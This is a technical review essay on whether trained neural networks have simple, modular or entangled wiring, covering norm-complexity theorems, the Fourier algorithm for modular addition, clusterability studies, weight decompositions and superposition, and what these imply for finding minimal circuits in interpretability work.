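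The bias also depends on what a model was trained on. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a mixture of simpler and more complex tasks preferred the simpler explanation of the examples in their prompt, but a transformer trained only on the complex task did not. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies of simplicity bias in neural networks, including one by Nikankin and colleagues as evidence that the bias can be absent. The paper builds a preference for short descriptions into the training objective instead of relying on ordinary training to produce one.

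### Small weights and small circuits

Two recent theorems are more relevant to wiring because they relate simplicity to the weights themselves. Developers often train with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This favours networks with a small *norm*, a measure of the total size of the weights.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to what the earlier layers passed on. The theorem uses a kind of norm that gives more importance to weights with more influence on the output. A simplified version is

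R(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖,

where the second factor measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the weight θᵢ. If R is small, one can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections, up to a constant factor, and change the output by only about ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that leaves on the order of 10,000 connections, however large the original network was.

One can then turn the pruned network into a similarly sized circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Conversely, if small circuits of gates approximate a function well, and the function does not change too abruptly, some ResNet with a small R also approximates it. Because the two directions do not match exactly, minimising R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible. If 1,000 gates are enough, the circuit could have about a million.

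This is more encouraging for interpretability than a bias towards simple functions, because a network with a small R must contain a small part that nearly reproduces its output. Based on the argument behind R, one could look for such a part by removing connections at random, keeping influential ones more often, and rescaling those that remain. The result has different weights from the original and its output is only approximately right, so it is not quite a sufficient circuit. It may also be much larger than necessary.

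It is less clear that training makes R small. Jacot proves that, for functions that only very large circuits can approximate closely, circuit size behaves almost like a convex quantity, the kind that gradient descent is good at minimising. But Jacot does not prove that gradient descent finds a near-minimum, and leaves that to future work. Such a proof would be remarkable, because no known algorithm finds the smallest circuit for a given function much faster than brute force.

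Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects the norm directly to program length. The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can run any program if they have enough time and memory. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of some smallest step δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. For a network that computes f, the smallest possible norm satisfies

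min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' sizes and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right side is about 50,000.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. If there are N of them, giving the position of each takes about log₂ N bits, so the list takes about N log₂ N bits. This cannot be much less than K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a weight matrix. A comparatively small part of the network reads the matrix one entry at a time, and another part runs the program.

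So a network with almost the smallest possible norm can be a general-purpose computer running a compressed program stored in its weights. An analyst who worked out what each part of the network does would still have to understand the program, which could be harder because the program is short.

Both theorems describe the best networks that exist, whether or not training finds them. Musat says that the main results concern only global optima, not the training process. No training method can always reach Musat's minimum. The theorem also covers networks that output a fixed string, so a method that always found the smallest norm would give arbitrarily large guaranteed lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do. This is also a worst-case argument, so training might still come close to the minimum on real data.

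Musat also doubts that typical weight settings resemble the minimum. Suppose someone draws the weights of larger and larger looped transformers independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks outputs anything. It is therefore unclear whether the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in ordinary networks extends to looped ones. Musat leaves open whether random networks with a growing number of non-zero weights might still favour short programs in some other way.

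### Simple functions with complicated wiring

A bias towards simple functions does not rule out the 11-neuron Set Cover network, because that network only copies its input bit. The random networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled had this bias, but their wiring was not simple. Each had about 2,000 weights and biases, practically all non-zero, even when it gave the same output for every input.

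A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that weight decay would remove the unnecessary connections. The Set Cover network has 17 connections of weight 1. Removing the neurons for sets C, D and E leaves 10, and a single connection from input to output would do the same job. Any penalty on the total size of the weights favours the single connection.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* reports on networks whose connections follow known interactions within cells. The researchers added false connections at random and tracked their weights during training. Training tended to prune the false connections, and did so more under a stronger penalty on squared weights.

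At an exact minimum of the norm, the reply works completely for global queries. If some neurons could be removed without affecting the output on any input, setting their weights to zero would reduce the norm without changing the function. The minimum global circuit is therefore the whole network, apart from any neurons whose weights are already all zero. This makes the query trivial to answer, but the answer doesn't help an analyst who hoped to find a small part responsible for the behaviour.

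The usual form of weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, does not always remove duplicates, though. In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight of 1 has a penalty of 2. Two neurons whose four weights are all about 0.71 together produce the same output and also have a penalty of 2, so weight decay does not favour one neuron over two. With two hidden layers, a single chain of neurons has a penalty of 3, while two parallel chains that contribute equally to the output have a penalty of about 3.8. Unequal contributions give a smaller penalty, but it is still above 3, so weight decay does favour the single chain. In Musat's theorem, non-zero weights cannot shrink below δ, so splitting a computation in this way never lowers the norm.

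Training also normally stops before the norm reaches its minimum, so how far it has simplified a network depends on when it stops. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training data and starts to do well on new data only much later, with weight decay driving the change. If training had stopped when the network first fit the data, an analyst would have received the memorising network. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) discusses a related late simplification. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, with boundaries where neurons switch on or off, and computes a linear function within each region. Experiments show that the number of regions near the training data can fall sharply late in training.

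Even perfect pruning would not make local queries easy. For example, a network could take a whole Set Cover problem and a choice of sets as its input, and output 1 if the chosen sets cover every element. It has an input neuron for each set, which is on if the set is chosen, and one for each set-element pair, which is on if the set contains the element. An "and" neuron for each pair is on if the set is chosen and contains the element. Each element has an "or" neuron, which is on if any of its "and" neurons is on, and the output neuron is on if all the "or" neurons are.

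This network has 50 neurons for five sets and four elements. A few lines of code can describe its function and its wiring for any number of sets and elements. Removing any neuron would change the output for some input.

Suppose the input is the earlier problem with sets A to E, all of them chosen, so the network outputs 1. To reproduce this output, a circuit needs the output neuron and the four "or" neurons. For each element, it also needs at least one "and" neuron and the input neuron for the same pair. That makes 13 neurons, plus one input neuron for each set the circuit relies on. The smallest cover is A and B, so the minimum sufficient circuit has 15 neurons. Any other Set Cover problem can be entered in the same way, so finding the minimum circuit for a given input is NP-hard even for this regular family of networks.

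Training might produce a different network for this task, but the example shows that a short description, even of the wiring, does not guarantee that queries are easy. The difficulty here comes from the input, and the query may be easy on most inputs that occur in practice. The simplicity argument would therefore also need an assumption about the inputs to rule out hard local queries.

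## The argument that training builds modular mechanisms

Another set of arguments concerns the wiring directly. A network is *modular* if it divides into parts that each do a separable job and have few connections between them. If training builds networks this way, an analyst who wants to know how a language model closes brackets could look for the part that does it and ignore the rest. An analyst can't do this with the 11-neuron Set Cover network, because whether a circuit needs one set neuron depends on which others it keeps. Even if training does produce modular wiring, that might not make the hard queries easy.

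### Why training might favour separate parts

One reason to expect modular networks is that the tasks have parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d variables *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on at most a small constant number of variables, and the number of these smaller functions grows at most polynomially with d.

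Deep networks can use this structure to approximate such functions with fewer parameters. For an error of at most ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network that mirrors the function's structure needs on the order of d/ε². With ten variables and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, that is ten billion parameters for the shallow network and a thousand for the deep one.

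Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because one can translate a program that computes it into a circuit of logic gates with few inputs each. They conclude that practically all current learning problems have this structure. The theorem is too general to help interpretability, because it also applies to the function computed by the previous section's network, which checks whether chosen sets form a cover. Finding that network's minimum circuit for a given input is NP-hard.

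A second reason is that gradient descent may learn simple parts first and build on them. Take a function of inputs that are each 1 or −1:

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The value of x₁ alone helps to predict the output, so gradient descent can learn to use it early. The network then needs only one more input to form x₁x₂, and another to form x₁x₂x₃. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input or pair of inputs would help to predict it, so the network would have no simpler term to learn first. Functions like f are called *staircase functions*. As Danhofer and colleagues report, Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent can learn them in polynomial time if it trains specialised networks one layer at a time.

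No such result covers ordinary training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are compositionally sparse functions that no efficient method can learn from examples. Danhofer and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent alone finds the smaller functions inside a deep network. They also point out that one function can have many decompositions, and that nobody knows what determines which one a network learns.

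A third reason is that modular solutions should do better on new data. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) explains that there are fewer compositional functions than functions in general, so a learner restricted to them is less likely to pick one that fits the examples by accident. But gradient descent uses only the training data, so good performance on new data can favour modular networks only indirectly, for instance because developers discard models that generalise badly.

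*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) combines these ideas into the hypothesis that deep learning is a search for simple programs, where a program is anything built from simple pieces that each use few inputs. One of its main examples is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dog heads and receives strong connections from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help the network recognize wheels, faces and buildings.

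Furman doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis. Nobody has defined what counts as a program in a space of continuous weights, where one mechanism can change gradually into another. Nobody has explained either how gradient descent could find short programs efficiently, when every known method of searching for them directly takes exponential time or longer.

### Modular addition, step by step

The clearest example of a learned algorithm is the Fourier method for modular addition mentioned at the start. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out all its steps in small transformers that add two numbers modulo P, as on a clock face with P hours. The method treats addition as rotation around a circle.

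The network first converts each number a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. For k = 1, these are the coordinates of hour a on the clock face. The middle layers then combine the coordinates of a and b with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb).

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, which is the sum over its frequencies of

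cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

For example, 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. With k = 1, the number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2, which is at 60°. The scores for three frequencies follow.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 3 | Total |
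|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, but with all three, the scores for the wrong answers cancel or turn negative. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

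They confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations, and by observing the effect of removing particular frequencies. They also showed that it develops gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, and that the memorising components disappear later.

This mechanism has clear parts, which are frequencies rather than neurons. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) isolates the algorithm's contribution to the output by projecting the output onto a few perpendicular directions that correspond to the algorithm's key frequencies. A query that can only keep or remove whole neurons might not separate these parts as neatly.

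The same trigonometry appears in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds it in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies a network so simple that one can work out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. The trained weights are close to these but quite noisy.

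Training does not always produce this algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues tend to learn a different one. The paper calls the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Small changes in width or attention strength can abruptly change which of the two a network learns, and some networks learn still more complicated solutions. The number of frequencies also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer perceptrons used about half as many frequencies as the modulus (about 56 for a modulus of 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

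So even on a task this simple, an analyst cannot assume that a new network works like the last one. The finding that networks often contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm running in parallel matters more for circuit queries. If different subsets of these copies can each give the right answer, the network has several sufficient circuits, and an analyst looking for the smallest has to compare combinations, as in the Set Cover network.

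### Clusters in the weights

Modular addition is one small task, so several groups have tried to measure modularity more generally. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which the neurons are points and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. The researchers divided the neurons into 12 clusters and calculated the share of each cluster's total link strength that went to other clusters. The sum of these shares, the *n-cut*, is 0 if no links cross between clusters and 12 if all of them do.

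Their basic networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify small images of digits or clothes. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average cluster's link strength led outside it. Training almost always lowered the n-cut. This could happen just because training makes some weights much larger than others, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the results. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffled versions, as were networks with 90% of their weights pruned.

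The results for larger networks were mixed. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. But networks of a similar type trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with pruning. The group's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared pruned networks with 320 shuffled versions each. Every network trained on images of clothes was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled versions, but this was true of only two-thirds of those trained on digits and one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

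These figures may understate the modularity, because finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard and the researchers used a fast approximation. A more serious problem is that a cluster of strongly connected neurons need not do a separable job. Filan and colleagues tested this indirectly with pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to add the class numbers of two unrelated images, so processing each half separately would help. In the other, both images belonged to the same class. Relative to shuffled copies of themselves, networks trained on the first version were more clusterable than those trained on the second, as expected if clusters reflect functions, but their n-cut was no lower.

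*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies a similar approach to GPT-2, an early language model. It links two of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between words, if it finds a communication channel between them. Of these heads, 133 form one connected group with 717 links, and an algorithm divides this group into five communities. The division's modularity, which compares the number of links inside communities with the number expected by chance, is 0.283. This is little evidence of structure, since the best division of a random graph with as many points and links would score roughly 0.27.

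The membership of the communities is more informative. GPT-2 has five *induction heads*, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and the algorithm puts all five in the same community on every run. If the 133 heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, the chance of all five landing together would be about 0.2%. But the algorithm always splits up three heads that copy names in a well-studied circuit, placing two with the induction heads and the third in a different community.

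### Separate functions and duplicated parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering neurons because one neuron can carry information for several functions while separate weights compute each one. They looked for modules among the weights instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a *mask* that kept as few of them as the network needed to perform one chosen subtask.

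One network learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the middle layers than in the first and last, so the network had specialised to some extent.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. An efficient programmer would write one adder and use it for both sums. The researchers found the weights needed for a + b and deleted them. In ordinary feedforward networks, accuracy on a + b fell to 20%, but accuracy on c + d was still 94%. In LSTMs, the figures were 2% and 100%. The networks had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights.

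The two adders are evidence against the idea that training builds reusable parts, at least in these networks. They are less of a problem for interpretability, because they serve different outputs and an analyst can study each on its own. But the analyst has more to study, and understanding one adder may not reveal how the other works. In tests on commands and mathematical problems, networks also used special weights for particular combinations of instructions, even when the same rules governed every combination.

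*Break It Down* (Lepori et al., 2023) is more favourable and presents evidence that networks can have compositional structure. But all studies that rely on masks are limited because a mask shows only that some set of weights is enough for a subtask when the rest are removed, not that the full network performs the subtask with those weights alone.

### Decomposing the weights of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) address this weakness with a stricter test. They split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces called *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the model's activations and writes to another, so it can span multiple neurons and attention heads. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each word. The others must be removable in any combination,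 wholly or partly, without changing the output much. During training, an adversary searches for the removals that change the output most.

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. The method could have used up to 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at each position in a text. When the researchers doubled or quadrupled the number of subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that this number depends on the model and not just on the method's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues do assume some modularity, namely that a typical network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, but the method could still have found more active parts.

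However, those parts leave out much of the model's ability. Using only the subcomponents it supposedly needed for each word, the model predicted text as well as the original had after about 12% of its training, compared with 82% when all the subcomponents were in place. This is still a good result for the field, since the only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for a method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million units.

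One of their examples shows that a small circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone reproduce this prediction and raise its probability to 0.895. They form two short pathways, one carrying the information that the princess is female and one responding to the verb. But when an adversary restores some of the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A circuit selected to withstand such interference has 150 subcomponents. The additional 144 seem to matter largely because they suppress competing predictions, which the six don't need to do when everything else is removed.

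By the usual definition, then, the six-part circuit is roughly sufficient, yet it leaves out most of what the model does to make the prediction. It also violates the condition Hadad and colleagues need for their guarantees, that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. If a decomposition fully met Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, its circuits would satisfy this condition, but their own decomposition meets the standard only in part. An adversary that takes 20 steps to find harmful combinations changes the model's predictions moderately, but one that takes 320 steps destroys them. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear how much resistance to such adversaries a good explanation needs, because requiring complete resistance could rule out explanations that most people would accept.

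Some evidence suggests that parts recur across prompts. For "The prince lost", the equivalent circuit for "his" has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appear at the same position in the circuit for "her". An analyst who understood one circuit would therefore find the other easier to understand.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a related method to a larger model, Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They tie each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes, partly because parameter decompositions are "otherwise nonunique". If the same weights can be decomposed in several ways, finding one tidy decomposition does not show that the network works only in that way.

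### Attribution graphs and the choice of examples

For the largest models, the best-known evidence comes from *attribution graphs*. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret, then trace how strongly each unit influences later ones on a given prompt. Danhofer and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed separate steps for "Texas" and "capital" before the answer, "Austin", which suggests that the model combined two facts instead of recalling a memorised phrase.

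Most results are less clear. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute may also look more modular than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained such substitutes for their small model and found that the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. When more units are available, a broad feature splits into several narrow ones. The number of parts in an attribution graph therefore depends partly on how large the researchers made the substitute. The graph records how much one unit influenced another but not the calculation that connects them, so one cannot compute the output from the graph alone.

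Researchers also tend to choose examples that are likely to work. Modular addition has an exact mathematical solution, and brackets follow strict rules. Bushnaq and colleagues changed a single subcomponent of their model so that it completed emoticons with a surprised face. They describe this example as cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after noticing that a few subcomponents dealt with almost nothing else. These successes show that training can produce modular mechanisms, but they provide little evidence of how much of a large model consists of them.

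Furman accepts that clean results are rare and suggests that they come from unusual constraints, such as the sparse connections of image classifiers or the strong regularisation in the modular-addition experiments. In Furman's view, other networks also contain programs, but in a form that researchers can't read with current tools. Furman compares them to the microprocessor of an old Atari games console, which Jonas and Kording (2017) studied using the methods of neuroscience. They recorded from single transistors and disabled them, but learned little about how the games worked, even though the chip was running a program. Likewise, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things might be a sign that the program's parts don't correspond to individual neurons.

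This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a failure to find modules can always be blamed on the tools. It also removes much of the reason to expect modularity to make circuit queries easier. Most of the hardness theorems concern sets of neurons, and modules that are not sets of neurons do not help with those queries. Similarly, an engineer with a games console's source code could still struggle to find the smallest set of transistors that draws a given character on the screen.

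## The argument that trained computation is entangled

The opposite view is that training entangles most computations, and that the tidy mechanism for modular addition is an exception. On this view, the same neurons or weights serve several unrelated functions, so the network cannot be divided into parts with separate functions.

The evidence for this view concerns three things. In a *distributed representation*, one piece of information is spread over many neurons, so a circuit that uses it may have to be large. *Redundant mechanisms* are separate parts that can each do the same job, so a network has several circuits for one behaviour, and removing one may change nothing. *Unwanted interaction* occurs when a behaviour is disturbed by parts of the network it does not need, so a circuit that works alone can fail when the rest of the network is present.

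### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, such as one procedure for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage behind them.

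A fractured network repeats the same work, but each copy handles different inputs, so one cannot necessarily replace another. For example, Csordás and colleagues found two adders in one network. Entanglement is a form of unwanted interaction. The ideal alternative to fracture and entanglement is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart.

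The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Position is a network's only input, so a picture of a neuron's output at every position shows everything the neuron computes.

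One of these networks outputs an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the two images looked identical.

The pictures from inside the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks of fine detail, and the two sides of the face match only at the output, after 12 layers.

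Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorts the skull in a meaningless way. They found similar results with images of a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained network, weights that resize the apple also alter its stem.

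The trained network might be orderly along directions that do not line up with its neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues plotted the directions in which each layer's activity varies most, and these looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, and again only the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways. The random-direction test confirms that the two networks differ, but it does not rule out hidden order, because a random direction could easily miss a few meaningful ones. Networks with only ReLU neurons were also disorganised.

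Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call conventional SGD, meaning gradient descent on a fixed network with a single target. They do not think gradient descent must produce such representations, or that only gradient descent does. In earlier research, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when it had to match a fixed image without human guidance. They therefore suspect open-ended search matters more than the choice of algorithm.

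### One image is not much data

One objection is that these networks are tiny and each is fitted to a single image. A network can match every pixel by drawing each side separately, so training doesn't favor representing the symmetry once. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls would benefit more from reusing its parts. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training on two skulls, then four, then many more, but they leave the experiment to others. They add that more examples might instead produce more fracture with a lower error.

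The comparison also favours the evolved networks. People had selected these networks' ancestors over many generations, partly for images that could develop further. The ancestors of the skull were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Every target image was one that a compact, well-organised network was already known to produce.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. One run produced an image of a skull, and they varied the weights of the network behind it in the same way. The changes were fairly smooth, and most of the altered images still looked like skulls, unlike the images from the network trained by gradient descent. But no weight had a clean effect such as opening the mouth. The representation therefore fell between the two that Kumar and colleagues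 had compared.

This result fits the idea that open-ended search helps. But Earle and colleagues point out that the evidence is a single, cruder skull image, and that the evolved network's wiring evolved along with its weights, while the network trained by gradient descent had a fixed layout. The search was also not entirely open-ended, because the prompt instructed the models to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. The two papers also differ in the weights they display. Earle and colleagues showed those that changed the most pixels, while Kumar and colleagues tried to show each network at its best.

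Wiring seems to matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse connections, randomised their weights and trained them by gradient descent. Some of the resulting neurons were symmetrical. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining neurons more orderly. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect at the same size. The result also depended on depth, and the best depth differed for each image.

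Do and colleagues scored a network by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the image still showed the same object. A weight with almost no influence would pass this test, so the score measures robustness as well as organisation.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but changed what it optimises. While the main network learned to draw the butterfly, a second network was trained to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The training objective penalised the main network for activations that the second network reconstructed badly. This produced more regular and symmetrical neurons than ordinary training, though not from every random starting point.

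So gradient descent can produce orderly neurons when something besides the error on the image favours them. But orderly neurons do not guarantee a single mechanism for each job. In one version of the method, many neurons showed nearly the same regular pattern. If such copies can replace one another, an analyst would still have several circuits to choose from.

### Disturbing one part by training another

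Retraining a network on part of its inputs tests for unwanted interaction more directly, because entanglement should damage the network's behaviour on the rest. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) ran this test on the function |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

They built networks by hand that form this sum once and use it for both sides, and trained others by gradient descent. They then retrained all the networks on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it back to 1. After 20 such cycles, the hand-built networks kept the negative side much better than the trained ones. When the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not share the symmetry, the hand-built networks lost their advantage.

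This is evidence of entanglement but not of fracture. Consider a network that computes

a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x).

The network is fractured because the weights a and b set the slope separately for positive and negative inputs. Retraining on positive inputs changes a but not b, because the neuron for negative inputs is off. Returning a to 1 therefore restores the original function. This shows that a network can have duplicate mechanisms that don't interfere with each other, which is much better for an analyst who wants to study one of them.

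Lehman and Stanley found a similar difference with the Picbreeder images. They retrained the skull networks on the area around the mouth, opening and closing it 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the networks trained from scratch gradually corrupted it. When the researchers instead painted an X on one side of the skull, all the networks degraded.

They also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with outgoing connections so weak that the images did not change at first. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot, in every task. This could be a concern for large models, which may have a lot of spare capacity, but the experiment covers only these small networks. It also changes weights through training, whereas a circuit query removes neurons without changing the other weights.

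### Five features in two neurons

Overlap can also be useful because it lets a network represent many more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are present at once. In this arrangement, called *superposition*, features share neurons by having overlapping directions. A simple example shows that superposition can be an efficient use of neurons, as well as what Kumar and colleagues suggest it probably is, a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry.

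Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values, positive or negative, are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. Each of five features has an arrow of length 1 from the origin. The arrows are 72° apart, and the first points right. The network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the total extends in that feature's direction.

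If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° = 0.31, and those for the other two are cos 144° = −0.81. These four unwanted readings are the *interference*. When two features are present, each reading is the sum of the readings the two features would produce separately.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
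|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The next layer can remove most of the interference by subtracting cos 72° from each reading and applying a ReLU. When feature 1 is active alone, or features 1 and 2 are active together, only the readings for the active features stay positive. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, only reading 2 stays positive, so the network misses both active features and wrongly detects feature 2.

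Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of five features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about one input in 1,000. If each is present on 20% of inputs, this happens on 26% of them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so a network with large layers can store many rare features with little interference.

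In superposition, features are represented across multiple neurons and interact in unwanted ways. Removing the second neuron in this example leaves feature 1 intact, erases features 2 and 5, and makes features 3 and 4 indistinguishable. Feature 2 has a definite direction, but keeping or removing whole neurons cannot isolate it.

### Computing with overlapping features

A network can also compute with features in superposition without separating them first, which makes this way of storing them matter more for circuits. Suppose a network must determine, for every pair of 1,000 on/off features, whether both are on. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) can do this for one pair, so the obvious design needs one neuron for each of the 499,500 pairs.

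Suppose each of 10,000 neurons is connected to a random tenth of the features. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. About 100 neurons are connected to both members of any given pair, and the network uses their average output as its answer for that pair. If only those two features are on, the average is 1. If only one of them is on, along with some third feature, about a tenth of the 100 neurons are also connected to the third feature and wrongly output 1. The average is then about 0.1 instead of 0, which is still easy to distinguish from 1. The errors grow as more features turn on.

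*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) analyses a construction of this kind that needs fewer neurons. When only a few of m features are on at once, the construction approximates the answers for all pairs with roughly m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, that is on the order of 10,000 neurons. The paper also shows how extra layers can correct the errors, so that a deep network can keep computing in this way.

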